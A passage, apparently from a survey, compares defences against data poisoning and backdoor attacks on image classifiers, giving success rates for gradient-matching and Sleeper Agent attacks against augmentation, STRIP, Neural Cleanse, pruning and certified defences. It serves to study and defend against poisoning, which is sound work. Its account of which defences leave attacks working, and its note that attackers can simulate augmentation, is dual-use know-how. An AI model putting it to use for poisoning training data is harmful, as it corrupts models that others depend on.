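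Another defence, FrieNDs, adds two kinds of noise to the training images: weak random noise, and noise computed for each image to disturb the model's performance as little as possible. Hong and colleagues found that 8% of gradient-matching attacks still succeeded against it and that Sleeper Agent had a 14% success rate, with model accuracy at about 87% in both cases. They left adaptive attacks on FrieNDs to future work.

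Strong augmentation reduces accuracy less but also protects less. Mixup kept accuracy at 91% but lowered Sleeper Agent's success only to 70%. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, worked better against visible patches. In Geiping and colleagues' tests with patches on 5% of the training images, it reduced success from 70% to 26% for a noisy pattern and from 80% to 26% for a logo, with almost no loss of accuracy. Those triggers were in the training images, so the result may not hold for a hidden trigger. Attackers can also simulate augmentation while computing poisons, as they already do with crops and flips.

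### Repairing or monitoring a trained model

Defences that act after training mostly look for backdoors, since an attack on a single target image leaves no trigger to find. Souri and colleagues tested several against Sleeper Agent. STRIP blends each test image with other pictures and rejects it if the prediction hardly changes, which suggests a trigger. With STRIP in place, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, did not flag the poisoned class in any trial.

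Pruning suspicious neurons reduced the attack's success rate to 51% with accuracy at 80%, or to 28% with accuracy at 72%. Anti-backdoor learning tries to identify poisons early in training and then make the model unlearn them. The attack still succeeded 60% of the time after 20 epochs of unlearning, which had cut accuracy to 65%.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, even one designed against that defence, can change a prediction. For deep networks, those limits are far below the usual poison budgets.

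With private training, each altered example can raise the probability of the adversarial label by at most a factor of $e^\rho$, where $\rho$ is the privacy parameter, plus a small allowance. At $\rho=1$, a 1% chance can rise to about 2.7% with one altered example and 55% with four. With five, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Hong and colleagues say the guarantee holds on CIFAR-10 only against an attacker who alters a single image.

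Other methods train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote, so each altered image can affect only one model. Run-off election, a recent version, trains 250 models. An attacker who altered one image in each model's share could in principle control every vote, so the method can't guarantee protection against the usual 500 altered images. With a simple majority vote, that guarantee would require more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 CIFAR-10 images. In practice, run-off election reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 10% and of Sleeper Agent to 12%, with about 70% accuracy.

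Hong and colleagues' denoising defence also has a certificate, for a version that trains many models on differently noised copies of the data and takes a vote. If a share $p$ of the models gives the winning label, the prediction is safe from any change to the dataset smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, $p$ is a cautious estimate from the models' votes. Even if 10,000 models all agreed, the radius at $\sigma=1$ would be about 3.2 with 99.9% confidence. Changing every pixel value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16 already gives a distance of 3.48. Doing this to 500 images gives a distance of about 78 ($\sqrt{500}\times3.48$), 24 times the radius.

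Hong and colleagues' certificate covers changes to the whole dataset, but they convert the pixel bound into a distance for only one image. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee protection against the attacks they tested. It also doesn't cover triggers, because a trigger changes the test image as well.

Denoising nevertheless stopped most of those attacks at noise levels where the certificate gives no useful guarantee. Hong and colleagues say this gap may exist because the mathematical limits are too cautious or because current attacks are far weaker than the strongest possible ones.
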